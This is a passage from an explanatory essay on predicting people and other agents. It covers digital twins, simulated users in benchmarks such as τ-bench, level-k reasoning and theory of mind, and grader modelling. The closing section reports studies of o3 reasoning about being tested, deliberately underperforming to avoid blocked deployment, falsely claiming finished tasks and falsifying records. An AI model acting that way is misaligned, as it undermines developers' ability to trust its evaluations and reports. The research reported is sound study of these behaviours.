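The contrast is most likely due to how closely the information bears on the question. Opus 5.5 judged that people had stated the answers to 10.5% of their survey questions in their interviews, and had stated or implied the answers to 41%. Nobody stated how they would play a game, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. This would also explain why views on zoning failed to predict views on surveillance cameras, and why personality scores only weakly predicted opinions about luxury goods. But it is not a complete explanation, because interviews still added about five points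 on survey questions whose answers people had neither stated nor implied.

Relevance may also explain why fine-tuning has had mixed results. The fine-tuned model in the interview study learned from participants' responses to the same surveys and games. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, tested it on their new studies, and found no significant improvement. Using GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help either. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with most of the randomness in its output turned off.

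They also tried Centaur, the model trained on 160 psychology experiments. It was more accurate than the version of Llama it was built from, but less accurate than GPT-4.1. Centaur had been trained to answer one question at a time, but never to use a description of a person, so the test may have understated what this kind of training can do. Adding personal information raised the correlations of both Centaur and Llama.

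Twins built for a single narrow task can show clearer gains. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tested how well language models predicted people's ratings of messages' content and of how much the messages helped with coping and quitting. Without personal data, the models predicted the exact rating 24% to 39% of the time, and their agreement with people was close to chance. Putting six to ten examples in the prompt raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. The twins' accuracy was in the low to mid 40s, and their agreement beyond chance rose to between 0.18 and 0.24, where 1 would be perfect.

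Choosing the right evidence should also help, but it is hard because the passages that resemble a question don't always reveal how the person will answer it. In the mega-study, a summary a tenth as long as the full data worked about as well. But when Li and colleagues had a search system keep only the five most relevant exchanges, accuracy on responses to a change fell to 51.9%, lower than that of any model with the full conversation.

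Other researchers can't easily check the strongest results in favour of twins, because the interviews are private. Three of the interview study's authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The study's design, data collection and first analyses came before the company's founding, but the revision came after.

Even in the revised study, Park and colleagues don't recommend collecting detail for its own sake. They paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, and note that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth the cost if the task concerned exercise. The customer's two earlier complaints would probably help the shop's assistant more than 500 answers about her personality.

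## Where simulated users depart from real ones

A user simulator plays the human side of a conversation. It has to behave like a believable customer throughout, whatever the assistant does, but it doesn't have to match one particular person, as a digital twin does. A set of simulated customers should also differ from one another as much as real ones do.

### How a user simulator works

The shop could test its refund assistant without real customers by prompting a language model to play a customer. The prompt would include a goal (get a refund for headphones with a dead left speaker), a profile (an impatient woman who writes short messages and flies on Friday), and instructions to stay in character and reveal details gradually. The model writes an opening message, then takes turns with the assistant until the model produces a stop signal or the conversation reaches a length limit. A program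 then scores the result, for example by checking whether the right refund appears in the shop's database.

Developers use simulators mainly because conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and AI assistants for *SimulatorArena*. Each took more than 20 minutes on average and cost $5 to $7, while a simulated version cost at most 17 cents. Simulators also let developers give two assistants the same test, or train an assistant on thousands of conversations before customers use it.

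### 451 people and 31 simulators

τ-bench, a prominent test of this kind, has an assistant handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people in the United States. Three people played the customer in each of 165 tasks, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. Afterwards the people rated the assistant in a survey, which most of the models also filled in.

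To compare the models with the people, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100:

- **Style:** how long, polite and varied the user's messages are.
- **Information:** how much the user reveals, and how early.
- **Clarification:** how often the user expresses doubt, asks questions or pushes back.
- **Reaction:** how often the user shows frustration, makes accusations or changes plan.
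- **Ratings:** how close the simulator's survey answers are to people's.
- **Success:** how closely the assistant's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people, across five bands of task difficulty.

The first four scores average several measures, each calculated as:

score = 200 × (smaller of the two values) ÷ (simulator's value + people's value)

GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 47.6. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, which gives a score of 6.7.

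| Customer played by | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Success | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (one group against another) | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
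| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 89.9 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 86.1 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, but it still scored well below people. Stronger models weren't reliably better simulators. The index rose with capability among OpenAI's GPT models, but not in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, scored 13 points higher than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

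Most general-purpose simulators also made the assistant's job too easy. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, which means it failed about 40% less often with the easiest simulator than with people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, answered in full, polite sentences and finished in three. In another task, the assistant opened the wrong booking. The person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and agreed to change the wrong booking.

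These success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check of the database, but the people considered the assistant successful in 71% of the conversations that the check counted as failures. When GPT-5.1 simulated users' ratings, it rated the assistant more human-like than the people did, by 55% of the scale's length.

One obvious fix is to describe in the prompt how real customers behave. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28% of its total, closer to the 11% for real people. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for real people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

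### Customers who can say no

The people in that study were also playing assigned roles. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) argues that this hides an important kind of error. In τ-bench, the simulator receives a goal and may stop only when it has achieved it. It can't lose interest, and neither can a paid participant who has been told to book a flight. If a shop tells a simulated customer that she wants to buy new headphones, the test can't show whether the shop's assistant would have persuaded her if she had been undecided.

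Chen therefore used real decisions. The data came from 2,790 conversations in which an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service talked to parents about their adult children. The parent went on to pay in 793 of them. Chen took 374 of the conversations, stopped each at up to three points, and had a language model write the parent's next message from the conversation so far and the parent's profile. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

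The simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.40 steps for parents who didn't pay, compared with only 0.09 steps for those who eventually did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for their simulated versions, and considered a purchase in 21.9%, compared with 40.1%. In one example, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulator produced a question about the price.

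This simulator had no instruction to show interest in the product. Removing the assigned goal makes refusal possible, but the model still refused too rarely. Chen attributes this to training that rewards models for being helpful and engaged and includes few examples of people losing interest.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. Its bias fell to +0.10 for non-buyers but became −0.19 for buyers, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other. That seems too harsh, because the simulator was given only the conversation so far, whereas Chen sorted the conversations by how they ended. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations up to some point, and only one later pays. A perfect simulator would produce the same range of replies for both, so its replies would seem too keen compared with those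 of the parent who left and too reluctant compared with those of the parent who paid.

The instructed simulator's errors fit this pattern. About 28% of the parents in the full data paid. Weighting parents who paid and parents who didn't by their shares of the full data gives an average bias of about +0.02 with the instruction and +0.31 without it. The ordinary simulator was clearly too willing to pay, but instructions may be able to correct this.

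### Matching replies and matching a population

A simulator whose every reply is believable can still misrepresent real customers as a group if it keeps producing the same sort of customer. Comparing averages can miss this lack of variety.

Suppose 75 of every 100 customers in the shop's past chats sent seven messages and 25 gave up after three, for an average of six. A simulator whose customers all send six messages matches that average, but none of its customers gives up early. The shop uses the simulator to compare two assistants. One offers £20 at once, and half of all customers accept. The other asks questions first and makes its offer after the customer's fifth message, and 60% of the customers still present accept.

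| Assistant | Acceptances from 100 simulated customers | Acceptances from 100 real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Offers at once | 50 | 50 |
| Asks questions first | 60 | 45 |

The simulator overstates the second assistant's result by a third and makes the worse assistant look better.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured such differences for 24 simulators. They used 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each simulator the goals of the real users. Their method has three steps:

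1. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, including how they make requests, respond to answers and give background.
2. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compare the share of real conversations in each cluster, *P*, with the share of simulated ones, *Q*.

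The main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*:

divergence = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

It is zero when the shares are identical. It rises when a simulator leaves out common behaviour or adds behaviour that is rare among real users.

Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by only 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, while the closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest on coding, produced too few terse, commanding users and too many who offered thanks and pleasantries. Larger models were again closer to real users only in some model families.

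Many simulators resembled one another more than they resembled people. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. If several simulators favour the same assistant, they may do so because they share the same faults. Mixing simulators with different faults helped a little. Drawing conversations at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the coding divergence to 0.226.

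### Learning from real users

The most direct way to make simulated users more realistic is to train a model on what real users write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained a model, UserLM, on about 344,000 ChatGPT conversations to produce the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The model received the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. It also learned to signal the end of the conversation after the last answer.

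UserLM was much better at ending conversations where real users had ended them. It scored 63.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false endings, while ordinary assistants told to play a user scored at most about 15. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and coding problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did.

Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't have people try the same problems. UserLM often added requirements that weren't in its assigned goal, so some of the assistant's failures may have come from the simulator's mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the assistant succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specialised simulators than with people, apparently because the simulators followed complicated instructions badly. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

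UserLM's results also varied greatly between tests. It was the closest of the 24 simulators to real users on writing, although its training data overlapped with that test. But it scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. It was trained on people's free-form chats with ChatGPT, which is poor preparation for playing a customer with a particular order number and a list of conditions.

To test whether a simulator has learned more than the habits in its training data, researchers can give it an assistant unlike any in that data. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes. Most of the conversations were with a good assistant, but about a fifth were with one designed to misread requests and dwell on irrelevant details. The researchers built two simulators using only the conversations with the good assistant. One was a fine-tuned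 model, and the other looked up similar conversations to use as examples. With the bad assistant, both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. A simulator given only instructions adapted less realistically.

Even so, a model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones recognised nearly all the simulated ones, giving them on average a 0.4% chance of being real. A much simpler program that used only words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Some of the differences are therefore superficial, and may not affect how well an assistant performs.

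A third repair improves the description of the user without changing the simulator. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, 2026) wrote a description from a real conversation, had a simulator act it out, and compared the result with the original. They used the differences to improve the description, then trained a small model to write the better version directly. A language model rated how faithfully the simulated users matched the real ones from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.95, compared with 3.90 for descriptions by GPT-5.5. The divergence from the real users' behaviour fell from 0.315 to 0.273.

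These gains shrank when the simulated user had a new task. A description based on another of the same person's conversations worked only modestly better than one based on a stranger's. But the stranger's description was still much better than none. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the simulator how real users behave in general.

### Which errors matter for which use

Simulated users need the least realism when they are used to rank assistants, because errors that raise every assistant's score equally don't change the order. Dou and colleagues compared simulated and human ratings of nine assistants. Adding a profile of each user raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. In tutoring, the best profile covered only how the student interacted, such as message length and whether they asked for clarification. Adding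 more traits made the simulator follow the interaction traits less well.

These correlations probably overstate the simulators' accuracy. The profiles came from the same conversations the simulators were imitating, and people rated most of the assistants about equally on documents, with only the two weakest standing out. A simulator that can spot a weak assistant may not be able to tell two good ones apart. For ranking, an omission matters only if it affects some assistants more than others. For example, leaving out users who quit favours assistants that ask many questions.

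When the shop wants to know how often its assistant will succeed, errors that affect every assistant equally matter too. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulators made assistants look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the estimate. They were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. Simulated customers' lack of impatience, vagueness and refusals also affects the estimate. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

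Training is the most demanding use of simulated users, because an assistant can learn to exploit a simulator's errors, as it can with a flawed grader. In Chen's data, real parents considered a purchase 45% of the time after a sales pitch, while simulated parents did so 75% of the time. An agent trained on those simulated replies would learn to pitch more often than it should.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different user simulators, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The copy trained with a role-playing language model had earned higher scores in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. They preferred the copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58% of the time.

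On a separate benchmark of real requests, these two copies differed most on creative writing and role-play. They did not differ significantly on maths and coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves. Giving the role-players personalities narrowed the gap but did not close it. Using a larger model to play the user clearly helped only when that model had learned from real users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) likewise found no stable advantage in training with a 120-billion-parameter role-player rather than a 20-billion-parameter one.

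The simulator can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulators rated each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view, and training on these ratings produced better assistants than training on ratings from an outside model. But the improvement was measured on a benchmark, not with real users, whose satisfaction is hard to infer from text. In ConvApparel, a language model's estimates of shoppers' satisfaction correlated at only 0.17 with what the shoppers reported, and other people reading the conversations did no better.

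An easy way to catch some of these failures is to test the trained assistant with a simulator that wasn't used in its training. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained with role-players did much worse when tested with the simulator based on real users. The assistant trained with that simulator still did well with the role-players.

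## How many layers of mutual modelling help when the other agent adapts?

Real people, unlike simulated users, can change their behaviour because an assistant has learned to predict it. Suppose the shop's assistant learns that customers who mention a flight usually accept £20, and starts offering them less than it offers others. Once customers notice, they will stop mentioning their flights, and the prediction will fail because the assistant acted on it.

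Albrecht and Stone explain that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour because changing behaviour is harder to track. The hardest agents to track are those that model the modeller. To predict such an agent, the modeller has to work out what the agent expects the modeller to do, and the agent may be reasoning in the same way. This reasoning could go on forever, so the modeller needs to know when to stop.

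### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Economists study this problem with a simple game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The level-k model sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. Level-0 players don't think about the others at all, and the usual assumption is that their guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses this rule to convert levels into guesses:

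guess at level *k* = 50 × (2/3)*ᵏ*

Players who are perfectly rational, and know that everyone else is too, all choose 0, but people choose much higher numbers. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives about 37 as the typical first guess in the original experiment, one or two steps down from 50. If the average is 37, the winning number is two-thirds of that, or 24.7.

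| Player | Guess | Distance from 24.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 50.0 | 25.3 |
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 8.7 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 2.4 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Assumes perfect rationality | 0.0 | 24.7 |

The level-2 player does best because real people are, on average, a little below level 1. A level-3 player does slightly worse than a level-1 player, and assuming the other players are perfectly rational works almost as badly as not thinking about them at all.

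Real groups contain players at several levels. Cognitive hierarchy models account for this by assuming each player believes the others are spread across all the lower levels. For example, a player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half are at level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and guesses two-thirds of that, 27.8.

A few levels are enough to describe human play. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) say that people reach at most about four levels in experiments. They also cite a study of guessing games in which people averaged fewer than two.

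### Where each extra layer pays

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij tested when deeper reasoning is an advantage. They had simulated agents with different orders of theory of mind compete in four games, including rock-paper-scissors.

1. A zero-order agent attributes no thoughts to its opponent. It expects another rock and plays paper.
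2. A first-order agent expects its opponent to reason like that and play paper, so it plays scissors.
3. A second-order agent expects its opponent to be first-order and play scissors, so it plays rock.
4. A third-order agent expects rock and plays paper, just as the zero-order agent does.

(The zero-order agent already responds to its opponent's habits, so it corresponds to level 1 in the guessing game, and the second-order agent to level 3.)

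With only three actions, the choices soon repeat, which might make deep reasoning look less useful than it is. The researchers therefore included a version with five actions, in which these four agents would all play differently. They also included a bidding game that requires planning over several rounds. In all four games, first- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind, while the third order added little, so the small number of actions can't be the only reason that deeper modelling brings smaller gains.

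All four games are purely competitive, so choosing at random is again a safe strategy, but it earned only average scores in rock-paper-scissors programming contests. The winning program in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponent's play and allowed for the fact that the opponent might be doing the same.

The benefits of each layer are different when both agents can gain. In the trading simulations of *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), first- and second-order reasoning both helped, with diminishing returns after that. But in *Negotiating with other minds* (2017), where negotiators didn't know each other's goals, first-order reasoning helped little and second-order reasoning helped a great deal. Second-order reasoning let agents consider what their own offers would reveal. A customer uses second-order reasoning when she asks for £40 partly to make the shop think she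 would never accept £20.

How much theory of mind helps also depends on how much the situation changes. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), agents traded coloured chips that they needed to cross a board. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, agents could learn from experience which offers worked, and theory of mind added little. When all three changed every game, past offers were a poor guide and agents with theory of mind scored higher.

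*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes an American military research programme that built AI coaches with abilities like theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams. Those abilities were largely redundant because the teams could do well without much social interaction.

Prediction can become less useful as more agents do it. In a simulation of foraging animals, *Collective motion of predictive swarms* found that looking further ahead got predictors more food when they were a small minority, but less when most of their competitors were also predictors.

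People adjust their depth of reasoning to their opponent. *Negotiating with other minds* found that people used second-order theory of mind when their trading partner was able to use it. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) notes that people don't seem to start using higher orders without such prompting. A modeller that measures a person's depth against a simple opponent may therefore underestimate how deeply they will reason against a better one.

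### The cost of going deeper, and of going too deep

Each layer multiplies the work if the modeller is unsure what kind of agent it faces. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate the increase for interactive POMDPs, their framework for planning around other agents. If the modeller considers *M* possible models at each layer, planning with *l* layers requires solving on the order of *Mˡ* single-agent problems. With ten models per layer, that is about 100 problems for two layers and 10,000 for four.

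The level-k model avoids this growth by assuming a single type of opponent at each level. Four levels take only a few calculations, but the prediction can be wrong if the opponent stops at a different level from the one assumed. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a second-order agent plays rock because it expects scissors. It would lose to a zero-order opponent, which plays paper, while a first-order agent would have beaten that opponent. De Weerd and colleagues' agents are partly protected from this mistake because they can also reason at orders below their maximum.

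Language models can now reason many levels deep, but they often misjudge how deep to go. Zhang and Sarkar tested four recent models in games where each level from 1 to 10 has a different correct action. In one game, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player asks for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

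The researchers either told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned or showed it 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of scores across the four models, using the least random of three sets of past moves.

| Game | Correct when told the opponent's level | Correct when inferring it from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting points | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
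| Auction where losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a fixed sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, most of their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, and they rarely got a step wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest scores in that condition because it usually stopped one level short. When the models had to infer the level, they sometimes took too many steps. Against an opponent that didn't reason about them at all, they often took several unnecessary steps even after correctly identifying what it would do.

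Extra layers of modelling don't always help. *CHBench* (2025) fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices, and Zhang and Sarkar report that going beyond level 4 did not improve the fit. In *HARBOR* (2025), a simulated auction, knowing its rivals' personalities raised a language-model bidder's profit rate from 23.5% to 26.2%, but also predicting how those rivals saw the bidder didn't always raise it further.

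Modelling another agent several layers deep in a single round doesn't guarantee adapting to it over many rounds. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes play a ten-round game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. People typically contribute about half their money at first and less as the game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models also didn't hold back in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. This may not apply to stronger systems, since Teo cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round.

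### When no amount of depth is enough

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games perfectly rational players can't all learn to predict one another, whatever method they use. Their example is matching pennies, in which players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, both players can work out that the only equilibrium is to choose at random with equal probability, so each can predict the other's probabilities but not the next coin.

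Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks, such as an ice cream for one outcome and a coke for another. Now neither player knows exactly how much each outcome is worth to the other. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The players' interests are almost exactly opposed, and every equilibrium of the underlying game requires them to randomise over all their actions.
- Their exact payoffs contain small random differences, set once before an endless series of rounds. Each player knows only their own.
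- They learn about each other only from the actions they observe.
- They are perfectly rational, so they always choose the action with the higher expected payoff, however small the difference.

A player learns to predict its opponent when its forecast probabilities get closer to the opponent's true ones, apart from increasingly rare errors. The theorem shows that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict.

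The proof is easiest to follow for players who care only about the current round:

1. Suppose that A expects B to play tails. A's best reply is to play tails, with certainty.
2. If B predicts A well, B will expect tails and play heads, so A's prediction was wrong. The same thing happens if A starts by expecting heads. The players can both predict well only if at least one of them is randomising.
3. A perfectly rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff.
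4. That tie depends on the player's own payoffs and on what they predict. By any given round, only a finite number of different histories could have occurred, so the player could have reached only a finite number of predictions. Each prediction would produce a tie only for very particular payoffs. The payoffs can take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they produce a tie is zero.
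5. Neither player therefore randomises, and at least one of them is predicting badly.

Players who plan ahead could use more complicated strategies. Foster and Young show that if both predicted well, neither could expect to gain much from then on, and both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Randomising like this again requires exact ties, which have probability zero.

The theorem covers every way of learning from observed actions, so adding layers of reasoning doesn't avoid it. An outside observer may still find regular patterns in the players' average behaviour. In matching pennies, for example, if each player predicts from how often the other has played heads and tails, both play them in equilibrium proportions over the long run. Players can also learn to predict if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is actually using.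 Foster and Young note that this condition is hard to meet, because players' attempts to learn change their strategies.

The proof also depends on strict rationality, so it doesn't cover players who ignore tiny differences in payoff, since they could randomise without an exact tie. It also doesn't cover a modeller that can inspect its opponent's payoffs or program directly. The theorem doesn't apply to most people and AI systems for one of these reasons, though the loop in the first two steps can still make them hard to predict.

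### How tit-for-tat defeats a predictor

Even a simple opponent can cause this kind of trouble. *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (Freire, Arsiwalla and colleagues, 2019) tested four learning programs in five games with two choices each. One program learned directly from its rewards what to do after each outcome. The other three first learned to predict the opponent's next action. One opponent played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

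In one game, both players get nothing if they make the same choice. If they choose differently, one gets 4 points and the other gets 1. Alternating between the two choices is the best way to play against tit-for-tat and earns an average of 2.5 points per round. The program that made no predictions earned more than any of the three predictors in this game, but not in the others. One of the predictors was wrong nearly half the time.

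According to Freire and colleagues, the predictors erred because they didn't consider their own last action, which completely determines what tit-for-tat does next. Extra layers of theory of mind would not have supplied that missing information. When the researchers let the players watch each other move and change course during a round, the errors fell sharply.

A modeller that perfectly predicts another agent's next action can still do badly if it doesn't predict how its own action will change that agent's later behaviour. In Freire and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A program that correctly predicted every move by tit-for-tat and chose the best immediate reply would always defect. It would earn 3 points in the first round and 1 point in each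 later round, while a program that always cooperated would earn 2 points every round.

Accurate prediction can also make a player easy to exploit. In the 4-or-1 game, the program that made no predictions learned to go for the 4 points against the same predictor. The predictor correctly predicted this and made its best reply, which earned it 1 point.

### Opponents that look for the gap

An adaptive opponent can also make a model's average accuracy misleading. In Quillien and Taylor-Davies's simulations, an observer that ignored false beliefs lost little accuracy because such beliefs arose in only 1 case in 150. If an opponent benefited from making them more common, the same observer could become less accurate.

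Suppose that 1 in 150 of the shop's customers who ask for a refund has headphones that work. An assistant that believes every customer judges 99.3% of requests correctly, and at £50 per false claim it loses an average of 33p per request. Then someone explains the trick on a forum, and 30 in every 150 requests are false. The average loss rises to £10. A test on the shop's old records would still score the assistant's model at 99.3%, because those records predate the forum post.

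The shop could respond with a more detailed model of dishonest customers, but those customers could learn to get around that too. It could instead ask a random share of customers to return their headphones for inspection. Customers can't predict who will be chosen, and if enough false claims fail, making one is no longer worth the effort. Like the random player in rock-paper-scissors, the shop gives up some efficiency to become harder to exploit.

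### Predicting stronger and weaker agents

Two agents can be unequal in ways other than depth of reasoning. A weak chess player can confidently predict that a grandmaster will beat them without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. If they could reliably predict those moves, they could play equally well by choosing the same ones. To predict the result, they only need to know that the grandmaster wants to win and is good at chess. That is enough to decide whether to bet on the game, but it doesn't help them prepare for the grandmaster's next move. Their best guess is usually the move they would play themselves.

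A stronger agent can often work out the right answer, but to predict a weaker agent it has to work out which wrong answer that agent will give. This is why Stockfish, which plays chess far better than any person, matched at most 41% of human moves.

Language models have a similar difficulty imitating their predecessors. In a one-day test in 2026, an independent researcher asked GPT-5.4 to imitate the much weaker GPT-4o on multiple-choice maths questions. On 105 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong answer 24 times. When the prompt also told it to think first about the mistakes GPT-4o was likely to make, it did so 52 times.

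But GPT-5.4 seemed to be imitating a generic weaker model. When the researcher changed the name of the model it was supposed to imitate, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer under both names on 93% of the questions that the two named models had answered differently. The test was small, and looking only at questions that GPT-4o got wrong makes any prompt that causes more mistakes look better. Even so, the result resembles the findings on digital twins, which are better at capturing how a type of person would answer than how one individual would.

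A weaker model can also outperform a stronger one when it has more room to reason. In the same test, Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, got 38% of the maths questions right when it answered immediately and 85% when it could reason step by step. GPT-5.4 scored 74% without written reasoning, so it would have struggled to predict Haiku's correct answers.

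## What AI systems learn about the graders that train them

Predicting the grader can also help an AI system score well in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the system's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader might be a set of tests for computer code, another language model or a person.

A system can score well without modelling its grader. If the grader of the shop's assistant favours replies that open with an apology, training will make apologies more common, even if nothing inside the assistant represents a grader. But a system that forms beliefs about its grader can use them on tasks unlike any it was trained on.

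### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning concerns grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied this in OpenAI's o3 during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before OpenAI had trained it for safety. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the situation the task describes. For example, a model that has to fix some code is metagaming if it wonders which hidden tests will run on its answer, whether or not it guesses correctly.

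On tests of whether o3 behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which it mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, even though the training included no tasks of that kind. On tests of ability the figure stayed at zero, but metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in one test metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

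Later safety training had very uneven effects. The table compares o3 late in the ability stage with the version that OpenAI released.

| What the test checks | Metagaming, late in ability stage | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it falsely claims to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given |
| Whether it underperforms on purpose when a high score would block its deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |
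| Whether it falsifies records that break a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the improvement in the last row means that o3 learned to behave well for the intended reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The samples involve different models, so the two rates aren't comparable. Newer models still metagame. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed more than GPT-5.5 on training and evaluation tasks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on metagaming.

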